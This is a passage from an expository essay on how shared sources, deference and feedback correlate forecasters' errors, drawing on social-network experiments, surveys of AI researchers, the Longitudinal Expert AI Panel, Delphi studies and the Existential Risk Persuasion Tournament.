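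In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets with 2,885 participants in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* and concluded that the effect of centralisation also depends on the starting estimates. In the Zurich answers, for example, a student's first answer was usually closer to the truth than the ordinary mean, so letting one random student pull that mean towards their own answer would probably have improved it.

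### Why it helps if accurate people revise less

The decentralised networks improved because people differed in how far they moved towards their neighbours' estimates. In DeGroot's model, if everyone has the same number of neighbours and all ties run both ways, a person's influence is inversely proportional to the share of the distance they move in each round. Someone who moves a quarter of the way has twice the influence of someone who moves halfway. If everyone moved by the same share, they would have equal influence and the average would not change.

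Suppose a jar holds 600 candies and three people guess 300, 400 and 560, so the average is 420. In each round, the first two move halfway towards the average of the others, and the third, whose guess is closest, moves a quarter of the way. The group's average is 437.5 after one round and eventually settles at 455. When the average is too low, the most accurate people have mostly guessed above it, and because they move less, the others move up towards them. If the average is right, accurate people are likely to be on both sides of it, so their effects on the average tend to cancel out.

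In the networks Becker and colleagues studied, people with larger initial errors revised their estimates more, with a correlation of 0.41. This was partly expected, because people with large errors tend to be further from their neighbours and have more room to move. With that distance held constant, the correlation was still 0.25. The decentralised groups in which this correlation was stronger also improved more. Accuracy on one type of question barely predicted accuracy on another, so participants seem to have had some sense of how good each answer was.

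Becker's simulations show that the effect reverses if the least accurate people are the most stubborn. Even when accurate people resist changing their estimates, a group can give them too much influence, because the group's most accurate member may be less accurate than the average estimate. The expert who said 2043 was off by three years, while the average of the three estimates was off by two.

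### Letting people choose whom to follow

In *Adaptive social networks promote the wisdom of crowds* (2020), Almaatouq, Noriega-Campero and colleagues let groups work out which members deserved influence. Their two experiments had 1,421 participants in total, and groups of 12 estimated the correlation in a scatter plot in each of 20 rounds. Some participants consistently got clearer plots than others, but nobody knew how clear their own were. After round 10, the researchers reshuffled who got the clearer plots.

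In the first experiment, participants with neighbours either kept the same three throughout or chose up to three people to follow in each round, after seeing how everyone had performed. Letting participants choose reduced the error of the group's average by 18 percent compared with giving them fixed neighbours. The reduction was 40 percent in the last five rounds before the reshuffle and the last five of the experiment, when people had had time to find the best informed. In the second experiment, showing participants everyone's performance rather than only their own reduced the group's error by 16 percent.

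In the researchers' simulations, the networks' advantage over people working alone shrank as the feedback became noisier and eventually disappeared. Forecasters of quarterly figures could get such feedback, but people forecasting an AI milestone decades away have to decide whom to follow before they know who was right.

### Two field studies

Websites also show people earlier judgments, usually one after another. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. Over five months they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A fake upvote made later readers 32 percent more likely to vote a comment up and raised its final rating by 25 percent on average. Readers tended to correct fake downvotes.

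Although a comment has no true rating, the rise caused by the fake votes was pure distortion, because the votes were random and carried no information about quality. Readers corrected the downvotes but amplified the upvotes, so the distortions would not cancel out over many comments. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar experiment, in which the computer scientists Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger tracked 93,019 posts and found that a single random vote had a large effect.

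In 2020 the finance researchers Zhi Da and Xing Huang published a study of Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, which can later be checked against the actual results. They found that users who looked at more public information before forecasting gave less weight to their own knowledge. This made individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate. Because users chose how much to look at, Da and Huang also worked with Estimize on experiments that hid others' forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. The experiments confirmed that independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and the site switched to blind forecasting in November 2015.

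The same thing happens in the earlier example of 25 experts who have all read the same public report. If the organisers hide the report, each expert's typical error rises from 7.1 to 10 years, but the error of the average falls from 5.1 to 2.0 years, because the answers now contain 25 separate observations.

The order of events probably explains much of the difference between Estimize and the decentralised networks. Becker and colleagues' participants answered privately first and then revised at the same time. On an open forecasting site, early forecasts can influence all the later ones. Suppose three people forecast in turn, each giving half the weight to their own evidence and half to the average of the forecasts so far. In the average of the three forecasts, the first person's evidence has 62.5 percent of the weight, the second's 20.8 percent and the third's 16.7 percent. The first person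 is as influential as the centre of a network simply because they forecast first.

### Who gains from exposure

Suppose the three experts from the milestone example talk until they agree completely. Before they talked, their average was two years off, and their mean squared error was the same as if each had been about 6.5 years off. If the year they agree on is less than two years off, the group's answer improves and the members are also more accurate on average. If it is between two and 6.5 years off, the members are still more accurate on average, but the group's answer is worse. If it is further off, for instance because everyone adopts 2049, both are worse.

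The group's answer can also improve while its members do worse on average, but only if the spread of their estimates increases, which happened in just 9 percent of the cases that Pilgrim and Becker analysed. Seeing other people's estimates is therefore more likely to help someone who wants to improve their own forecast than a survey organiser who will publish only the average.

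## Deference and shared sources in surveys of AI experts

Experts who fill in a questionnaire alone can't copy earlier respondents. The largest surveys about the future of AI work this way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports one from 2022 with 738 respondents and one from 2023 with 2,778. Both surveys invited researchers who had published in the previous year at leading AI venues. The 2022 survey covered two machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. Answering privately prevents contact between respondents during the survey, but it doesn't change what they read beforehand, who employs them or why they chose to take part, and they all still face the same questions.

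### How wording moves everyone's dates

Grace and colleagues asked when AI would reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave a random half of the respondents three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half got three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave a probability for each. In 2023, answers to the first wording implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, while answers to the second implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years. Combining both sets of answers gave the headline figure of 2047, 24 years away.

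Respondents received one of the two wordings at random, so the two halves should have held much the same opinions, and the gap between their answers comes from the wording. The wording effect acts like any bias that all judges share. If everyone had received the fixed dates, the survey would have reported a date about ten years later. Mixing the two wordings is a sensible precaution, but it gives the right answer only if their biases cancel.

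Another question produced an even larger gap. When Grace and colleagues asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the 50 percent date was 69 years later, in 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks. The choice of word may not explain the whole gap, because only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and respondents made forecasts for several individual occupations before the one for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap.

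The respondents' opinions also moved together over time. Between a 2016 survey and the 2022 one, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2061 to 2060. A year later, after the launch of ChatGPT, it was 2047. AI researchers had all watched the same events, and their answers can't show whether they correctly took in new evidence or overreacted in the same way.

The 2023 forecast had a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, which Grace and colleagues attribute to the larger sample and not to growing agreement. The interval shows how precisely the survey measured researchers' average opinion, not how close that opinion is to the truth. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, their average would be barely more accurate than the average of 100 of them.

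### Timelines that may come from ten people

Some people who give a date for advanced AI have taken it from somebody else. Sam Clarke discussed this in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, an October 2022 post on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. He suspected that few people who quote timelines had worked them out themselves. Everyone might be treating everyone else's view as independent when all their knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people".

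Clarke feared that people would become too sure of their forecast dates, and that the community would think it had settled the question because it kept hearing the same views. He also thought that people who often talk to each other might come to agree without good reason. He asked people to say whom they were deferring to, and how, instead of just giving a number such as "median 2040".

Suppose 1,000 respondents each repeat the date of one of ten experts, whose errors are independent and equally large on average. If a share w_j of the respondents repeats expert j, the average of all 1,000 answers has an effective number of judgments of

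$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Suppose 1,000 survey respondents each repeat the answer of one of ten independent, equally accurate experts. To find how many independent answers the survey effectively contains, square the share of respondents who follow each expert, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. If each expert has the same number of followers, the 1,000 answers count as ten. If 40 percent of respondents follow one expert and the rest divide evenly among the other nine, the sum is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2, and the 1,000 answers count as five.

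People don't always notice that they are deferring. One reply to Clarke's post described someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for various technical reasons. The listener may think the reasons convinced them when they actually trusted the speaker. Clarke didn't count it as deference when someone examines an argument and finds it persuasive. But people hear arguments from others who chose which ones to pass on, so even careful listeners may all have heard the same selection.

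Clarke then asked users of that forum and the related site LessWrong to rank the three people they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), written with McCaffary, reports answers from 91 users. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a report that used biological comparisons to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down.

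Some of these sources overlap. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because they thought the three held views based on similar assumptions or arguments. Averaging those views would therefore give fewer than three independent judgments. Still, Clarke found more variety than he had expected, and more people who relied on their own view. The survey supports a milder version of his suspicion, in which a few people have a lot of influence but are not the only sources.

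Even that conclusion holds only for the 91 people who answered. Anyone who saw the post could take part, so the sample may not represent the forum's users, let alone AI researchers. The survey may also understate deference, because people with their own views may have been keener to respond, and some may have claimed more independence than they had because the community admires it. Clarke also suspected that some of the less popular sources deferred to the popular ones, which would be deference the survey missed.

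### When deference helps

An individual often has good reason to defer to specialists. Nobody has time to work out every important question, and specialists have evidence that others lack. People who know little about a subject are also poor judges of their own reasoning about it. But specialists disagree about AI timelines, so deferring means choosing whom to follow. A person can bet on the inside information of the heads of AI companies, or on the track record that successful forecasters have in other subjects.

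Deference can make a survey's average less accurate even when it makes each respondent more accurate. Take again 25 people whose own forecasts have a typical error of ten years, and suppose they all adopt the date of an expert whose typical error is five. Each person halves their error, but the average of their answers also has a typical error of five years. That is worse than the two years they would get by averaging their own forecasts if their errors were independent, but slightly better than the 5.7 years they would get if those errors had a correlation of 0.3.

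Copying the expert and averaging private judgments work equally well when the correlation is about 0.22. Deference therefore damages an average most when people would otherwise have contributed independent judgments.

People could avoid the conflict by keeping two numbers. They would report their private judgment in surveys and use an overall estimate, informed by other people's views, for their own decisions. A commenter on Clarke's post recommended something similar but warned that the two numbers tend to blend over time.

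### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a fixed group of people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, which included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy.

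Many of the experts share employers or contacts. Of the policy specialists, 75 worked at 17 organisations, and invited experts recommended another 172 people for the panel. About 28 percent of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of the people invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to match their share of the invitations, the results barely changed. This suggests that they did not distort the panel's averages much, although reweighting cannot remove errors they share with the other respondents.

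Before answering, panelists see background information, past data, links to sources and the rules for deciding the outcome. This helps them answer the same question, but it also gives them the same evidence. When Murphy and colleagues asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist, they showed panelists a baseline of 2 percent from an early version of a study. A later version implied 4.1 percent. The median expert forecast 18 percent for 2030. An expert who reached that figure by multiplying the baseline by nine would have answered 37 percent with the corrected baseline. Not everyone reasons this way, but the low baseline would have lowered the forecasts of everyone who relied on it. Panelists who consult the same AI model share another source.

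The panel's disagreement gives a rough clue about its errors. On questions that allowed experts to state a range, differences between experts made up 51 percent of the total variation in forecasts, and uncertainty within each expert's range made up the other 49 percent. If the experts judged their own uncertainty correctly, the variance of their ranges would equal their mean squared error, s². The variance between experts in a large group is about s²(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their errors, so the two variances can be this close only if r is near zero. That would make the average of hundreds of experts almost perfect, which is hard to believe, so it is more likely that the experts' ranges are too narrow. If their errors correlate at 0.6, as in economists' inflation forecasts, the ranges should be about 1.6 times as wide.

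Panelists can compare their forecasts with other people's after the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the results, so others' forecasts may influence their answers in later waves. In April and May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 stands for a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap from 0.36 to 0.17. The two groups may have learned from each other's published forecasts or seen the same advances in AI, but these figures cannot show which.

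### A question about what the panel will say

In one first-wave question, Murphy and colleagues asked experts to predict their own group's answers. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best human minds. The experts estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario as the best match when surveyed in December 2030. On average, they answered 23 percent for rapid progress and 28 percent for slow. The original report presented the 23 percent figure as the chance of rapid progress.

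In December 2025 the forum writer titotal explained why these are different things. Let p be the probability an expert gives to rapid progress, a the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b the share who would choose it if it didn't. With a score based on squared error, the expert's best answer is

$$q=pa+(1-p)b$$

An expert who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely, and expects a to be 90 percent and b to be 20 percent, should answer 36 percent. If someone with the same view of the panel answered 23 percent, they would think rapid progress only about 4 percent likely. The answer is guaranteed to equal the expert's own probability only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and right.

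Many respondents probably didn't do this calculation. The scenario descriptions are long, and titotal suspected that some people gave their probability of rapid progress instead. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had made this mistake. The average of 23 percent therefore mixes people's views about AI with their views about the panel, in unknown proportions.

Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so researchers can't objectively score a direct forecast of it, but they can score a forecast of the panel's vote. Karger imagined a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say progress is rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his own opinion from his forecast of the group. The institute also pointed out that the report's main findings are based on many other questions,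 and titotal agreed that the criticism did not invalidate those findings.

This defence explains why the institute might want to ask the question, but not why it should ask only that question. Someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has an even chance, or that the panelists will answer at random. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking for a prediction about the panel, which researchers can score. That would preserve the private judgments with little extra work. The institute revised its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

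Scoring forecasts against the panel's later opinion can also hide a shared error. If most panelists misjudge AI progress in 2030, the people who predicted that misjudgment will get the best scores. The institute's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence has the same weakness, because it asks when more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem with the 23 percent figure, also objected that even the slow scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. If the lowest option already describes considerable progress, it may push everyone's answers in the same direction, much as the wordings did in the surveys by Grace and colleagues.

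### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, six of which were unsolved at the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance by the end of 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50 percent and another quarter gave no more than 10 percent.

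AI solved two of the problems within about 15 months. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. Independent mathematicians confirmed the day after the announcement that the proof passed several proof-checkers.

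The panel's question is stricter than this, however, because it requires the Clay institute to report a solution and a majority of five specialists to agree that AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Claude may well meet the second requirement, since MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says Alpöge credits it with a crucial suggestion. The first could take years, because Clay's prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

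The table shows how much this matters by giving the squared difference between the median forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

| Deadline | Median expert forecast | Squared error if the answer is yes | Squared error if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
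| End of 2040 | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The median forecast for 2027 was very poor if the 2026 proofs count as soon as mathematicians have checked them, but it will turn out to be very good if only a prize counts, because Clay can't award one before late 2028. Many of the experts with low forecasts mentioned the two-year wait. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, put the chance for 2027 at only 2 percent because of it. He gave 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040 in an interview with Reynolds, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

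Even if everyone had meant the mathematics alone, this outcome could not show that the experts' errors were correlated, because measuring a correlation takes many questions. When the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, every forecast below 100 percent is too low, so the experts would all have erred in the same direction even if their errors were independent.

A single event can still provide some evidence about whose view was better. Someone who gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving a problem by 2027 thought a solution six times as likely as someone who gave it 10 percent did. By Bayes' rule, a solution by then multiplies the odds in favour of the first person's view by six. That is substantial evidence, but someone who initially thought the 10 percent view 20 times as credible should still prefer it.

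The experts' written reasons give more direct evidence of shared sources. Those with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. Mayland called it the biggest factor in his forecast, but he suspected that some panelists had never seen it. Press reports had identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI solved it about 20 months after Hassabis spoke, so deferring to one well-placed person would have helped on this question.

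Earlier forecasts suggest that the panel's caution was part of a pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks. Those forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where participants also saw one another's arguments. Three misses in the same direction are better evidence of a shared error than one, but they aren't three independent tests, because the same general improvement in language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks.

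### What Metaculus shows its forecasters

When a question opens on the public forecasting site Metaculus, the site hides the crowd's forecast for a while so that the earliest answers don't sway the later ones. It then shows the crowd's median forecast, a range around it and the number of forecasters, and people can revise their own forecasts.

In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when humans or AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem was September 2031, with a range from October 2028 to February 2036. OpenAI's solution came two years before the start of that range, although the question may not count a problem as solved until later. The 61 Metaculus forecasters provide little independent support for the panel's low forecasts, because both groups could read the same news and later Metaculus forecasters could see the crowd's median.

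The period when the crowd's forecast is hidden can be very short compared with the life of a question. isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question about whether AI would solve the next Millennium problem opened on 14 August 2020 and stays open until the end of 2029. Its page dates the one-off "spot" score to 16 August 2020, and Metaculus usually calculates that score when it reveals the crowd's forecast. If it did so here, forecasters had two days to answer without seeing that forecast.

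## Delphi and other surveys that show experts each other's answers

Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast for a while and then shows it to everyone. A Delphi study does this more strictly, with a fixed panel. The experts answer privately, the organisers send them an anonymous report of the panel's answers, and the experts answer again, usually for two or three rounds in total. This is meant to let experts share evidence without the features of a meeting that make people follow one another.

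In a 1999 review of research on Delphi, the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright listed four defining features of the method. Each should remove a different source of herding.

| Feature | What happens | Source of herding it should remove |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody learns who gave which answer | Deference to senior colleagues, fear of looking foolish |
| Repetition | Everyone answers at once and can revise in the next round | Early speakers setting the direction, reluctance to back down in public |
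| Controlled feedback | Organisers pass on answers and reasons in a fixed form | Talkative or forceful people dominating |
| Statistical summary | Organisers calculate a median or average of the final answers | Pressure to agree on a single answer |

Experts on a Delphi panel can still follow one another, even when their answers are anonymous. Each expert sees the group's median, and someone who doubts their own answer may move towards it without learning anything about the subject. The method also can't remove influences the experts shared before the first round, such as the same reading or training.

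### The first experiment

Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force in its early years. In a 1963 article, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an experiment that RAND had run about a decade earlier but had not published for security reasons. Seven experts took the role of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs would be needed to cut American munitions production by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires, roughly a week apart, without meeting to discuss them. Between rounds, the researchers passed on facts that experts had asked for and considerations that others had raised.

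The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. The experiment showed that Delphi can bring experts' answers closer together, but it did not show that Delphi makes them more accurate, because nobody could check the estimates against a true figure.

### Agreement can grow while accuracy stays the same

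When experts move towards a reported median, their answers can converge without the median becoming more accurate, just as with an average. Suppose the three experts who forecast 2034, 2043 and 2049 for a milestone that arrives in 2040 twice move halfway towards their median, 2043. Their range shrinks from 15 years to less than four and no longer includes the true year, while the median is still three years too late. If everyone moves the same share of the way towards the median in each round, it never changes.

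People will also converge on a rating that the group did not originally support. In 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant described a Delphi study about goals for a school of education in Virginia. Participants initially rated one item below average. Cyphert and Gant then falsely told them that the group had rated it highly, and in the next round participants rated it well above average. The report contained no evidence about the item, so participants were responding only to what they thought others believed.

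The median can improve if people revise by different amounts. Delphi researchers call those who keep their answers "hold-outs" and those who change them "swingers". If the hold-outs are more accurate, the swingers' revisions move the median towards the truth, much as in the decentralised networks that Becker and colleagues studied. If the 2034 expert in the example had kept their answer while the 2043 expert moved to 2041, the median would have improved by two years. Organisers can't tell from the revisions whether the hold-outs know more or are just stubborn.

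### Delphi compared with meetings and plain averages

Rowe and Wright tallied the results of experiments comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Delphi also did better than the average of people who answered once without contact in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi did better than other structured group methods.

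If Delphi made no difference and each study were equally likely to go either way, at least 12 of 14 studies would favour it less than 1 percent of the time, and at least five of six would do so about 11 percent of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats ordinary meetings is therefore weaker than it looks, although it fits with what researchers know about status and dominance in groups. Counting studies also ignores the size of the gains.

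Rowe and Wright warned against generalising from these experiments because many of them differed greatly from a real Delphi. The experimenters often had students answer general-knowledge questions and gave them only the group's numbers as feedback. Students have little specialised knowledge to exchange on such questions, so the experiments may understate how much a panel of varied experts could gain. They may also overstate the gain for AI forecasting, where a panel may have no members who know the answer and keep to it when others disagree.

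### Feedback of reasons

If a survey shows experts each other's reasons as well as the median, they can see why others disagree, not only that they do, and can check those reasons. The 25 experts who had all read the same public report would have a typical error of 5.1 years if they adopted the group's average, but 2.0 years if they shared their own observations.

In 1996, Rowe and Wright had people revise forecasts after seeing no feedback, a statistical summary or other people's reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the other two groups, but only their changes tended to improve accuracy. In a 1974 experiment, Roger Best found that showing a Delphi panel reasons as well as the group's median and range made it significantly more accurate on one of two questions.

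When experts in a Delphi survey share their reasons, the same evidence can also be counted more than once. If ten experts in a round cite the same public statement, such as the one by Hassabis, the others see ten comments based on one piece of evidence. An organiser can reduce this problem by grouping comments that rely on the same source.

### A Delphi study of 272 AI experts

The method's largest recent use in AI was *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through invitations, colleagues' nominations, professional networks and a public sign-up form. Of 826 people whose invitations they could track, 163 completed the survey. Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves knowledgeable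 about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

In September 2025, the experts made their first ratings. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments continue their existing practices, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were and who was responsible for dealing with each risk. They could explain their ratings in writing.

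In October, the experts saw the panel's results and other people's anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. The feedback included histograms of how many people gave each answer, so the experts could see disagreement that a median would not show. In November, they repeated the process with October's results. To save effort, the questionnaire came with each person's earlier answers filled in. In total, 214 people, or 79 percent of the panel, completed all three rounds.

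With existing practices, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic precautions, five risks remained above 10 percent and all 24 were at least 5 percent. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average probability under existing practices, at 21.5 percent, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0 percent.

"Catastrophic" covered very different outcomes, including more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion and the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. If two experts both answered 20 percent, but one was thinking of a financial loss and the other of a war, their agreement would not make either estimate more credible.

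The 18 figures also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85 percent if they were independent, but 10 percent if they could only occur together. Saeri and colleagues warn against assuming a high overall chance, because they didn't ask about it and the risks are probably correlated.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary of the study, reports as a headline finding that 18 of the risks "carry" at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophe. But these probabilities are averages of the experts' estimates, and a minority of very high answers can raise an average substantially. For dangerous capabilities, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. With 100 to 120 raters, that implies a standard deviation of about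 25 percentage points between individual answers. If, for example, three-quarters of the experts had answered 8 percent and the other quarter 62 percent, the mean would be the same and the spread similar, but the median would be 8 percent.

The panel's composition may have raised the averages. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that each rated the areas they had chosen to work on. They call the results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is the difference between 20 percent and 2 percent.

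### What the final round can't show

Saeri and colleagues don't say in their description of the final results how much the ratings or their spread changed between rounds. An online chart from the project, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, also uses only third-round data. Readers therefore can't tell from the final results whether the feedback produced agreement, whether it raised or lowered the probabilities of catastrophe, or whether 18 risks would have passed the 10 percent threshold in September.

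Even a narrower spread in November wouldn't prove that experts had changed their minds. The 58 people who didn't finish may have had unusual views, so their departure alone could have narrowed the spread. The pre-filled answers can have the opposite effect, because they make it easy to keep an earlier judgment. This limits careless herding, but an unchanged answer might mean either that an expert considered the feedback and rejected it or that they clicked past it. Comparing the same finishers' answers in every round would remove the effect of dropouts, but it wouldn't show why an answer stayed the same.

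The written comments show that some experts did engage with the feedback. One raised their rating of governments' and regulators' responsibility "after further reflection". Another rejected the panel's majority view that model developers are primarily responsible for security flaws, and argued that whoever deploys the system is responsible. A third cited two colleagues' comments about how to measure harm and asked whether to compare AI's effects with a world without AI. Feedback that raises such questions is useful because experts who interpret a question differently may appear to disagree about the facts when they don't.

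Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus in the experts' five-point ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. Consensus required at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to match it (the supplement gives the second threshold as 50 percent). By this test, the experts agreed in 81 percent of the cases where the median vulnerability was 5, the highest rating, but in only 14 percent of those where it was 3.

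The second requirement explains part of this gap. When the median is 5, at least half the answers must be 5 because no higher rating exists, whereas the median can be 3 with far fewer than half the answers at 3. The definition therefore makes consensus easier to reach at the top of the scale, even if experts are no more certain about those ratings.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

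In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a design with more argument between participants. Its *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 experts and superforecasters spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, so each group could pool its evidence before meeting the other. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth they saw another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. Participants could also question one another directly, unlike in a traditional Delphi study.

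*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" between experts and superforecasters. At the end, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

If the groups had started with the same assumptions and differed only because each had evidence that the other lacked, sharing that evidence should have brought them together. But if they began with different assumptions, sharing evidence might not help. Suppose the experts' odds of extinction are eight times the superforecasters', and both groups accept a new argument that doubles the odds. The experts' odds are still eight times as high, and the gap in percentage points has grown.

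Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favour the explanation that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. These results fit this explanation, but different assumptions about the distant future could also produce extreme long-range forecasts.

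Even though the two groups didn't converge, the 169 forecasts may not all be independent, because members of each group may share assumptions and err together. Their team discussions may have strengthened this tendency. With the groups this far apart, the overall median also depends heavily on how many people the organisers recruited from each.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI achieved on three language-model benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad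 in July 2025.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU benchmark | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts did better every time. For someone who initially trusted both groups equally, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress if the results were independent. But if the same advances lay behind all four, so that they count as only one result of average strength, the odds are less than 3 to 1. The right figure is probably in between, since doing well on a reading test doesn't guarantee an Olympiad medal.

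Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were further off. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

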